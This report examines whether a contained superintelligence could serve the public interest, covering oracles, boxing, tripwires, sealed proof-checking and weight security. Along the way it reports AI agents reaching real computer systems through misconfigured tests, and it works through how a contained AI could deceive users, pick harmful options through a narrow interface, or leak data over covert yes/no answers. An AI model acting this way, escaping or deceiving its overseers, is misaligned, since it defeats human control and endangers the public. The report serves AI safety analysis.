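# Could a contained superintelligence serve the public interest?

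## What is being claimed, and what do its terms mean?

A contained superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far outperforms people in almost every field, and whose operators restrict how it can affect the world outside the computers it runs on. The idea dates back to at least 1993, when Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued that this kind of confinement was "intrinsically impractical". It is attractive because such a system might find new medicines or settle open scientific questions while the restrictions kept it from doing harm. People usually claim only that a superintelligence could be a tool for the public good if the right security measures were in place.

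TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports a similar conditional claim by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Wang thinks AI could leave everyone with greater agency, but probably only if the whole industry leaves what he calls the "default path". His condition covers more than security.

### Superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the field's vocabulary, defined a superintelligence as an intellect, of whatever kind, that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. A chess program doesn't qualify, because it beats humans by a wide margin in only one field. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, prefers "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", and adds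 that no agreed technical threshold exists. Zuckerberg's definition is stricter about breadth but doesn't require a large margin. The margin probably matters more for containment, since a barrier that holds against a system slightly cleverer than its designers may not hold against one that is far cleverer. This report adapts Bostrom's definition and uses "superintelligence" to mean an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field.

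The AI of late 2026 falls short of this, by more in some areas than in others. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, found with the company's model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that four machine checks of the proof finished without errors. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized an outside review of the company that same month as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

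Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of ability does not spread far beyond abstract subjects, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Such an uneven system would not be a superintelligence. Some of the benefits people expect from superintelligence might then come from lesser systems, which need lighter restrictions. The dangers could also come early. A system with one hazardous skill could test its containment long before it surpassed people at everything else. Breaking into computers is one such skill, and AI improved at it quickly during 2026.

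### Tools, agents and boundaries

Discussions of the claim tend to confuse two meanings of "tool". In engineering, a tool is a program that does one requested thing and stops, as a calculator does. An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps to achieve a goal. To fix a software bug, for example, an agent reads the code, runs tests and edits files until the tests pass. In politics, a tool is anything that serves the purposes of whoever directs it, so an agent can be a tool in this sense, as a firm of surveyors can.

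The claim about the public good depends only on the political meaning. The engineering difference still affects how hard containment is, because an agent must have channels to act through, whereas an oracle (an AI restricted to answering questions) needs only a way to deliver answers. Bostrom doubted that a very capable system would be safe merely because it wasn't built as an agent. A program that searches powerfully enough for good plans may return one that would work but that its users never wanted.

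Containment means limiting the effects an AI system can have outside its permitted channels, whatever it tries to do. A contained system's boundary is the set of channels through which it can affect anything outside. This includes a network cable, and also the person who reads the screen and acts on what it shows. A narrow interface is a boundary that allows only a short, fixed list of actions or kinds of output. For example, a system that can return only "yes", "no" or "don't know" has a very narrow interface.

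Alignment, unlike containment, means giving an AI system goals and dispositions that fit what people want from it. An engineer could in principle contain a system with terrible goals, or build one with good goals and no boundary. Containment is supposed to hold whatever the system tries to do, even if nobody knows its goals. That is much of its appeal, since researchers cannot reliably determine a trained model's goals from its workings. But containment provides no assurance about what comes through the permitted channels. An oracle that is allowed to send text could send misleading text even if the boundary worked exactly as intended.

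Containing a system's effects is also a separate job from preventing its theft. A trained AI model consists of numbers called model weights, and a thief who copies them can run the model with no boundary. Containment then fails without the system having tried anything. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) quotes US Senate testimony in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drew a similar distinction. He listed "access", which covers who can tinker with powerful AIs and under what rules, separately from "scope of actions", the ability to affect the world. Encrypting the stored weights helps control access but doesn't limit what a running model sends out through its permitted channels. Removing the network connection helps with both. Someone who speaks of "the right security measures" may mean either job, but a superintelligence would need both done.

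### Four kinds of capability control

Capability control is Bostrom's name for methods that limit what an AI can do, as opposed to what it wants. He sorted these methods into four kinds.

| Kind | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Operators restrict the channels between the system and the world | The system runs on a computer with no network link, and staff read its answers on one screen |
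| Incentives | Operators arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperation pays | The system earns a reward for each useful answer and loses the supply if it misbehaves |
| Stunting | Designers limit the system's abilities or its knowledge | The system runs on slow hardware and has no data about its operators |
| Tripwires | Automatic checks look for signs of danger and stop the system | A monitor cuts the power when the system attempts a forbidden connection |

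Of these, boxing comes closest to containment as defined above. Stunting makes a box easier to build by weakening the system inside, but it also makes the system less useful, and a superintelligence that is stunted enough is no longer a superintelligence. Incentives are an awkward fit in this scheme. Bostrom counts them as capability control because they change the system's situation and leave its goals alone. But they work only if the system wants the reward and expects to get more of it by cooperating than in any other way, so they cannot contain it "whatever it tries to do".

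Manheim and Homewood further distinguish control from oversight. Control acts before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight mostly detects failures and leads to remedies, and when it aims at prevention it needs a control to back it up. A tripwire that automatically cuts the power is control, while an alarm that alerts a member of staff is oversight, and its value depends on whether that person understands the alarm and can act in time. Manheim and Homewood give fuel injection in a car as an example of a process that is already too fast for a human to supervise in real time. A superintelligence would presumably be faster and much harder to understand.

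### What would make it a public-interest tool

"The public good" is too loose a phrase to test anything against, so this report uses its own working definition. A public-interest tool is a system whose benefits are widely shared, whose direction is accountable to the public, and whose risks to others are ones they could reasonably accept.

A system could pass two of these three tests and fail the third. Suppose a contained system designs a cure for a common cancer, and its owner charges more for it than most patients can afford. Then the benefits are not widely shared. Suppose instead that the owner gives the cure away, but a small board decides in private what the system works on next, and no outsider can question or remove the board's members. Then the system's direction is not accountable, even if the board has been generous so far.

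The test about risk is the hardest to state well. A failure of containment could harm people who never used the system, gained little from it and had no say in building it. The test cannot require consent from everyone on Earth, because nobody could obtain it. It must also do more than check that total expected benefits outweigh total expected harms, because some people could still bear a grave risk for almost no benefit. Reasonable acceptance is a standard between these two. It resembles the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who judged a principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. Polls have found large majorities in the United States and Britain opposed to developing superintelligence. This is weak evidence about acceptance, since people might answer differently about a particular system that had known safeguards and gave them a share of the proceeds.

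Containment directly addresses only the test about risk. Even perfect containment would not determine who benefits from the superintelligence or who gives it orders.

### The claim as five premises

The conditional as people usually state it leaves most of its assumptions out. With them written in, it rests on five premises:

1. The benefits of a superintelligence would be large.
2. Enough of those benefits would survive containment.
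3. Measures exist that would keep the risk low.
4. The people who build and run the system would adopt those measures and keep them up.
5. Whoever directs the system would answer to the public.

The size of the benefits (premise 1) depends on how much a superintelligence would add to what weaker and safer AI would deliver anyway. Outlook India lists Meta's hopes, including new medicines, faster engineering and personalised education, and describes them as prospects that existing systems have not demonstrated. The Riemann proof suggests that very capable AI could be worth a great deal to science, but it came from a system that is not a superintelligence, so some of that value may be available without one.

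Premise 2 is needed because restrictions make a system less useful. A system with no output is as well contained as possible, but useless. How much usefulness remains under containment depends on the kind of work, as the same proof illustrates, although it was not produced under containment. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. It runs to about 17 million lines. An output like that could pass through a narrow interface to a checker that accepts or rejects it, so nobody would have to trust the system that wrote it. But Understanding AI notes that mathematicians cannot yet tell whether the proof contains ideas of use elsewhere, which is a large part of why they wanted one. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems, but so far it only reduces the main inequality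 to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Understanding the proof requires a longer exchange with the system, or with others like it, and so a wider interface than checking it does.

Premise 3 requires that someone can build a measure that works and show that it works, not just describe one. In practice, this means making a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Manheim and Homewood argue that control requires either clear limits set in advance or human judgement in real time, and they think it far from clear that anyone can ever robustly control the most advanced AI. "Low" must also be defined as a probability over a stated period. For example, a containment system with a 1% chance of serious failure each year, independent from year to year, has about a 26% chance of at least one such failure in thirty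 years.

That arithmetic is one reason why premise 4 includes "keep them up". Another is competition. Frontier developers, the companies or bodies that train the most capable AI models of their time, lose speed and usefulness through containment, and may fall behind a rival that does without it. In 2026 AI agents under test got out of the environments meant to hold them, even though the firm testing them had strong reasons to prevent it. There may also be little time to build and test the measures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the outside review that McCandlish was summing up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the review found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used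 that estimate to forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human team without AI. Naam disputes forecasts of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply. If Naam is right, there is more time to build and test the measures, but that doesn't mean anyone will use it.

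Premise 5 concerns people and institutions, and present arrangements do little to show how it could come true. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap for going faster, which is a serious reason. Still, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) observes that such reviewers get access at the companies' discretion. The public can hardly hold a developer to account if it learns only what the developer chooses to release.

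The claim requires all five premises to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them. For illustration, someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole claim about a 33% chance. A person could therefore find every premise plausible and still think the claim is probably false. Premises 2 and 3 can't be settled separately, because both must hold for the same boundary, and a tighter boundary makes low risk easier to achieve but leaves less of the benefit.

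The words "if the right security measures were in place" cover only premises 3 and 4. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore both accept the conditional and disagree only about whether anyone can meet its condition. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR whom Mother Jones quotes, expects that AI systems emerging from a runaway cycle of self-improvement could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Her forecast concerns a world without adequate measures, so she could still think that adequate measures would make the technology a blessing. Wang is harder to classify because he believes a good future is possible but finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

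If "the right measures" means whatever measures would make the system safe, the safety part of the conditional is true by definition, and agreement of this kind means little. The claim has content only if the measures are specified and someone can check whether they work. A critic can also grant that the measures work perfectly and still reject the conditional, by arguing that a system so tightly contained would do little that weaker AI could not, or that its owners would be accountable to no one.

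## What could a contained superintelligence do for society?

Most people who expect superintelligence to bring great benefits have thought less about how much of that benefit would remain if it were contained.

### The benefits its advocates expect

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's then leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI could conceivably surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They gave two reasons for building superintelligence. They expected it to lead to a much better world, with astonishing economic growth and help with problems people have not solved alone. They also thought stopping it would be risky and difficult, since that would take something like a global surveillance regime.

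The second reason is about whether anyone could prevent superintelligence, and it does not support the idea that superintelligence would do good. Their evidence for the first reason was early gains in education, creative work and personal productivity, all from systems far weaker than the ones they had in mind. Their claim was conditional too, because they described the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe as an open research question.

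OpenAI has since become more cautious. After pausing work on its most capable models in September 2026, it issued *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, even if the system is perfectly aligned. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. In the meantime, people would go without any benefits that only a more capable system could provide. OpenAI did not estimate how large those benefits might be.

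Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made containment more central to his proposal in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He wants systems built for particular fields, with limits on their autonomy. He singled out AI companions that help people learn and manage daily life, expert medical diagnosis available everywhere, and cheap clean energy. The medical example has the most evidence behind it. Suleyman reported that a Microsoft system solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20% at most and needed many more expensive tests. These are the company's own figures, and famously difficult puzzles are a poor guide to how much ordinary patients would benefit.

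Despite the name, most of Suleyman's systems would not be superintelligences in Bostrom's sense, because each would excel in one field. He considers this an advantage, since specialised systems should be easier to align and contain. He wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how to contain a general superintelligence. His proposal therefore supports building narrower systems more than it supports building and containing a superintelligence.

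In a November 2026 statement that is mostly a warning, Alexandr Wang says he expects AI to become "the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field", as TheWrap quotes him. He thinks models are now intelligent enough but still lack know-how particular to each field, "plumbing" (presumably the connections to the tools and data that people use) and experimentation. If he is right, containment would sacrifice much of this benefit, because it removes much of the plumbing and every experiment that a system would run for itself.

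Wang did not say how the industry should keep the benefits while avoiding the loss of control he fears. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that Wang gave "no hint of what alternative he has in mind", according to Common Dreams. The same article lists common hopes among proponents, including cures for diseases, an end to scarcity and discoveries that would otherwise take centuries. Some of these may well need a superintelligence, but nobody has shown which ones do, and the case for accepting the extra danger depends on that.

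### What AI has delivered so far

Research by current AI systems gives some idea of what a superintelligence might do and how people would receive it. Mathematics has the longest record. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten problems, each with a machine-checkable proof in Lean. Finding all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the company's prices for a weaker model, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

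Two months later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the results into 372 families of related findings, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something publishable on about 9% of the problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

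OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after the release because a sign error had ruined the argument in one and the other two depended on it, and it revised fourteen more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by then, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but worries about possibly serious errors in the unchecked majority, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, because outsiders can't judge what the model is good at without them.

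A correct result can still be of little use. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and could not understand it. Michael Douglas of Harvard, however, thinks the day of the release began a new era for mathematics, Infobae reports. He could be right even if much of the collection proves forgettable. But the readers' complaints suggest that people's knowledge does not grow as fast as the supply of answers.

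There is less evidence from biology. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found a previously unknown enzyme system, which the company named ART, in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. An agent noticed short repeating pieces of DNA next to one of these genes, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

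Nobody yet knows what ART does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results "very interesting" but said they do not demonstrate gene editing. ART's novelty is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing, and had shared key findings with Claude while using it for code and drafts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his worry that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that Claude had not been trained on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

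Outsiders can't settle that disagreement from what the two sides have published. If Mestre is right about the training data, the episode is weak evidence that AI can make discoveries on its own. If he is wrong, human scientists had still made the discovery first, so the world gained less than it seemed to. Either way, the search was fast. Anthropic estimates that an expert would have needed weeks or months to do it.

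The episode is more encouraging about containment, because the agents worked on a database, which operators could copy onto a sealed machine, and human scientists did all the laboratory work. But Hindustan Times reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not rule out eventually letting Claude operate laboratory equipment. A contained system with that power would need a much wider boundary.

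### Oracles

The classic proposal for getting useful work out of a contained system is the oracle, an AI that only answers questions and leaves people to carry out its ideas. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined it at length in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Part of the danger is that a system far more intelligent than people might be very good at persuading them through its answers.

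Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, discussed tighter restrictions in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), including answers of only yes or no. An oracle limited to those answers can't flatter, plead or present an argument, but it also can't explain itself. A chemist could ask it whether one compound binds to a protein more strongly than another and test the answer in the laboratory, but it couldn't answer a question such as "Why do these compounds fail?"

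Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has advised building a restricted question-answerer, or oracle, before any superintelligence that acts. This order makes sense because an oracle's mistakes reach the world only if somebody acts on them, and its operators can learn from the ones they catch. But if users examine every answer before acting, an oracle can deliver progress only as fast as they can read, test and decide. That rules out the acceleration Wang expects, which would go "beyond what humans can understand or monitor", in the words that TheWrap quotes.

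### How people would check the answers

How much an oracle could contribute depends on how its users check its answers. If an easy and reliable check exists, they don't need to trust the system. If the only check is to follow the advice and see what happens, containment protects them very little, because the risky step takes place outside it.

| Output | What checks it | Time needed | What the check can miss |
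|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A small program | Minutes to hours | Whether the theorem means what people intended, and whether it matters |
| Drug candidate | Laboratory tests, then trials in patients | Years | Rare or delayed harms |
| Policy advice | Following it | Years, with no second attempt | What would have happened under a different policy |
| Control of a power grid | Letting the system run the grid | Seconds for each action | How it behaves in an emergency that has not happened yet |

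The trade-off matters most for drug candidates, since medicine is the benefit that advocates mention most often. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two to design and eight to test. A superintelligence that designed it instantly would save two years, making the whole process only 1.25 times as fast. Improving the candidates would help more than designing them faster. If one candidate in ten now passes its trials and the system raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. Strict isolation wouldn't reduce that gain, because a molecule can be described in a short message.

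Clinical trials can miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, there would be about 10,000 cases among ten million later users. Regulators accept this risk partly because such harms are normally accidental. A superintelligence with bad goals might deliberately design a drug whose harms trials would miss, so trials that are adequate for a human chemist's drug could be too weak for a drug it designed.

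Strict isolation removes most of the benefit for policy advice and power grids. Grid faults can spread in seconds, which leaves no time for a person to carry instructions from a sealed machine to the control room. As a partial solution, the superintelligence could write an ordinary program to run the grid in its place. Engineers would first inspect, simulate and test the program like any other software. But it would have to be simple enough for them to understand, which would give up any advantage from methods beyond their understanding.

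### A sealed system that returns only proofs

Mathematics is the best case for containment, and it is worth working through in detail. Suppose that a superintelligence runs on a sealed machine and its operators follow this procedure:

1. People write the statement of a theorem in Lean and pass it in.
2. The system looks for a proof and writes it to a file, which is the only thing it may send out.
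3. A separate machine with no network connection runs several checking programs on the file.
4. That machine displays "accepted" or "rejected" and deletes the file.

The operators then learn whether the system has proved the theorem, without anyone reading what it wrote. They don't need to trust the system, because no system, however clever, can write a valid proof of a false statement if the basic axioms are consistent.

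The November 2026 check of the Riemann Hypothesis proof was a real test of the third step, although the proof did not come from a sealed system. No person could check the proof by reading it, but one independent checking program accepted the complete proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A program with no mathematical insight can therefore check the work of a prover that is better than every mathematician, at least for whether its results are true.

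The first step needs more human care than it seems to. If the Lean statement differs slightly from what people meant, a system could prove the wrong theorem and still pass. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that volunteers put the agreed statement in its own file and used two independent tools to confirm that the proof established exactly that statement. Experts had already vetted the statement, which would not be the case for a new question. Information Age notes that AI-written Lean versions of mathematical results have had problems before, including one for the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid mechanics.

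The file itself could also be dangerous, since Lean source files may contain harmful code. The volunteers avoided this risk by checking an inert export, which contains the proof as plain data, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A sealed system should have to produce such an export from the start.

The checkers themselves could still be faulty. Lean relies on one small trusted program, and users who doubt it can export a proof and run other checkers on it, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2025), points out. This worked well for years, but then AI models became good at finding bugs. In 2026 people found a spate of them in Lean's checker and its rivals, according to *Riemann con leche* by Joachim Breitner (2026), a Lean developer. Breitner responded by writing a checker with a mathematical proof of correctness.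 He had not seen any AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to, but a superintelligence might. The operators would therefore want several checkers by different authors, including at least one with a correctness proof. Such a proof is much easier to get for one small program than for the entire boundary.

This interface would have let through all ten of OpenAI's August results, which had Lean proofs, but not the about 58% of October's main results that lacked them. The operators would never have heard of those. The interface would also have stopped the fatal sign error, which no sound checker would accept. Isolation might not hinder the search for proofs much, because most of the October results came from one fixed procedure, as The Free Press Journal reports. For the Riemann proof, however, Levent Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach before it went beyond his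 command of some of the mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The greatest loss is in the fourth step. International Business Times also reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, observed that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof. Mathematicians can at least study it, but if the file had been deleted, they would know only that the hypothesis is true. If the operators of a sealed system let people read such a file, they would be releasing 17 million lines of a superintelligence's writing.

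Proofs have uses outside mathematics. A system could supply software together with a proof that it meets a specification, for example that a medical pump never exceeds a set dose. The program itself would have to leave containment, and the proof would cover only what the specification mentions. If the specification didn't require the pump to keep working after a power cut, the proof wouldn't show that it does. Reliable software for pumps, aircraft and banks would still be a substantial public benefit, and one that people could check.

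### How much twenty answers can carry

Even in the proof example, the system can decline to prove a true theorem, though it can't get a false one accepted. Each question therefore gives it a choice between two outcomes. Two questions allow four patterns of answers, and twenty allow 1,048,576 (2^20).

The same arithmetic makes even a narrow interface useful. Suppose researchers have a numbered list of 1,048,576 chemical compounds and want the best one for treating a disease. They ask a yes-or-no oracle whether the best compound is in the first half of the list, discard the wrong half and ask again. After ten answers, 1,024 compounds remain, and after twenty, only one. That discovery might be very valuable, and the researchers can make it without reading a sentence from the system.

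But the system has also chosen one compound out of more than a million, and it may have deliberately chosen a bad one. No single answer would look suspicious. Ten more questions would let the system choose among more than a billion options. Limiting the size of each answer is therefore not enough without also limiting the number of answers and independently testing the option they select.

A narrow interface makes misuse much slower and harder to direct, though it doesn't reduce the risk to zero. A laboratory that asked ten yes-or-no questions a day would receive 3,650 answers in a year, which carry about as much information as 456 characters of ordinary computer text, or a short paragraph. An oracle that writes essays sends more than that in its first minute. The system could use the yes-or-no answers to send a message only if somebody outside knew how to decode them.

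### Would weaker AI be enough?

Many critics accept that AI could bring great benefits but doubt that a superintelligence is needed to get them. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He favours "tool AI", which lacks at least one of these and remains under human control. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes can outperform every biologist at that task without raising fears that it will take control from people.

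Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of restraint in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that forms theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. It could be broad and highly capable, but its designers would give it no goals to pursue in the world. An ordinary oracle might have goals but no means to act on them, whereas a Scientist AI is supposed to have neither, so it should have no motive to mislead its users. It is still unclear whether anyone can build a very capable system that reliably remains without goals.

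Defenders of superintelligence can reply that agents do better research. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system which chooses its own experiments, data and calculations will outperform one that waits for instructions. Wang's remark about experimentation supports the same view. This is a good argument for agents, but a much weaker one for contained superintelligence, because containment takes away many of those choices. A sealed agent can still decide which calculations to run, but it can't order reagents or try an experiment and change it the next day.

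A better reply is that some problems may be too hard for anything less than a superintelligence. Perhaps no collection of specialised tools would ever work out the biology of ageing, for example. That could well be correct, but the Riemann Hypothesis looked like such a problem too, and a lesser system helped to prove it.

Weaker AI already does well at the tasks that isolation hinders least, because their answers are easy to check. Developers can train a model on millions of problems if a program can mark the answers, so AI tends to improve fastest on these tasks, and a narrow interface also works for them. A contained superintelligence would thus be safest to use in fields where its advantage over weaker systems may be smallest, because people could hardly check its work in the fields where that advantage would be greatest.

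Tool AI and Scientist AI reduce the need for containment, but they would still need some security. A user, or a thief with the model weights, could turn a question-answering system into an agent by connecting it to a program that carries out its suggestions. A sufficiently capable Scientist AI would therefore need a boundary and protection against theft.

The value of a contained superintelligence depends on how much sooner or better its benefits would be than those of weaker AI. Suppose it would cure a disease that kills a million people a year, five years before weaker AI could. That would save five million lives. If a containment failure would kill all 8 billion people on Earth, an added failure risk of 1 in 1,600 would make expected deaths equal lives saved. Ten such cures would raise that break-even risk to 1 in 160, while a single cure that came only six months early would lower it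 to 1 in 16,000. This calculation leaves out future generations, every benefit other than longer life, and whether the people at risk are the ones who would get the cure.

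## What would the security measures have to include?

Whether anyone could keep the added risk of a containment failure below that break-even point depends on how much containment has to prevent. Disconnecting the system from the network prevents only part of it.

### Four ways to fail

The obvious failure is that the system causes harm outside its boundary, either by getting past a barrier or by sending something harmful through a permitted channel. An outsider could also steal the model weights. An insider with legitimate access could use the system for a purpose the public would reject, such as designing a weapon, even if every barrier worked as intended. Finally, a documented safeguard may not work because somebody set it up wrongly or never switched it on.

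There is already good evidence that misconfiguration of this last kind happens, even without a clever adversary. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the models didn't have to break out, because someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside tester's environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a longer gap, in which the company's filters against helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months.

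Earlier writers on containment concentrated on the system itself. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, proposes that software holding an intelligent program while researchers study it should guard against information leaks, manipulation of the staff and cyberattacks from inside the container. Those aims are still sensible. But a research container can stay shut between experiments, whereas a public-interest tool would have to take requests from many people for years without its safeguards lapsing.

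### Isolation and a narrow interface

Physical isolation puts the system in a guarded building with no cable or radio link to the outside. Network isolation allows some links but restricts them to approved traffic. Either makes it much harder for the system to reach other computers, or for a thief to reach the system remotely. Some outside groups test Anthropic's pre-release models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Anthropic now asks these groups to run the models without internet access by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. The testers should also have the model look for holes in its sandbox (the sealed computing environment it runs in), under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

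Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. In a separate effort that began in April, it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This makes misconfiguration less dangerous, because an engineer who forgets to write a rule loses a connection instead of leaving one open.

Isolation makes a system inconvenient to run. A sealed system can't look up a new paper or download a software fix, so staff have to carry everything in, and whatever they carry is another channel. A superintelligence would also probably need a data centre rather than one computer in a locked room, with technicians, deliveries and cooling equipment that breaks down. Isolation doesn't control what passes through the permitted channel or what the people around the machine might do.

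A narrow interface deals with some of the remaining risk, but like a yes-or-no oracle, a system behind one can't explain its answers and may still choose badly among the permitted ones. The program that enforces the restrictions could also contain a bug, although engineers can sometimes prove that a small program is free of certain bugs.

Limiting the output also slows theft. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and the only link out of the building carries 10 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights over that link would take about three years, even if a thief controlled it and nobody noticed. The limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

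### Protecting the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale for this problem. It identifies 38 routes of attack and defines five security levels, each corresponding to a stronger kind of attacker than the last.

| Security level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
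| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state hackers, in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The same hackers, when the target is a top priority |

Outsiders have little evidence of where today's frontier developers fall on this scale. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker introduced a personal estimate by saying that this is "not publicly stated anywhere". Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels for models of different capability, but these recommendations don't show what the company has achieved. The first edition of a detailed standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026, and the think tank IFP has proposed a national "sprint" to reach SL5. Probably no developer has reached it yet. Anthropic wrote that by April 2026 its exposure was growing faster than its defences,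 and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models among the areas where it must improve quickly.

High levels of security are expensive and hinder research, because staff can no longer keep copies of a model wherever is convenient. They also don't protect the know-how for building the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. A rival who learned it could build a similar system without stealing any weights.

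SL5, the top of the scale, covers attacks by the most capable human institutions, whether from outside or through a recruited insider. A superintelligence would by definition be more capable than those attackers, and it would already be inside the facility. SL5 would be a reasonable minimum for protecting its weights from people, but reaching SL5 wouldn't show that the system couldn't get the weights out itself.

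### Limits on staff, and records they can't alter

The simplest protection against insiders is to have fewer of them. Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Two-person approval prevents anyone from taking a sensitive step alone, such as copying the weights, changing the interface or acting on an answer. A thief would then need an accomplice. The two protections reinforce each other, because cutting a staff from 50 to 10 reduces the number of possible pairs of conspirators from 1,225 to 45.

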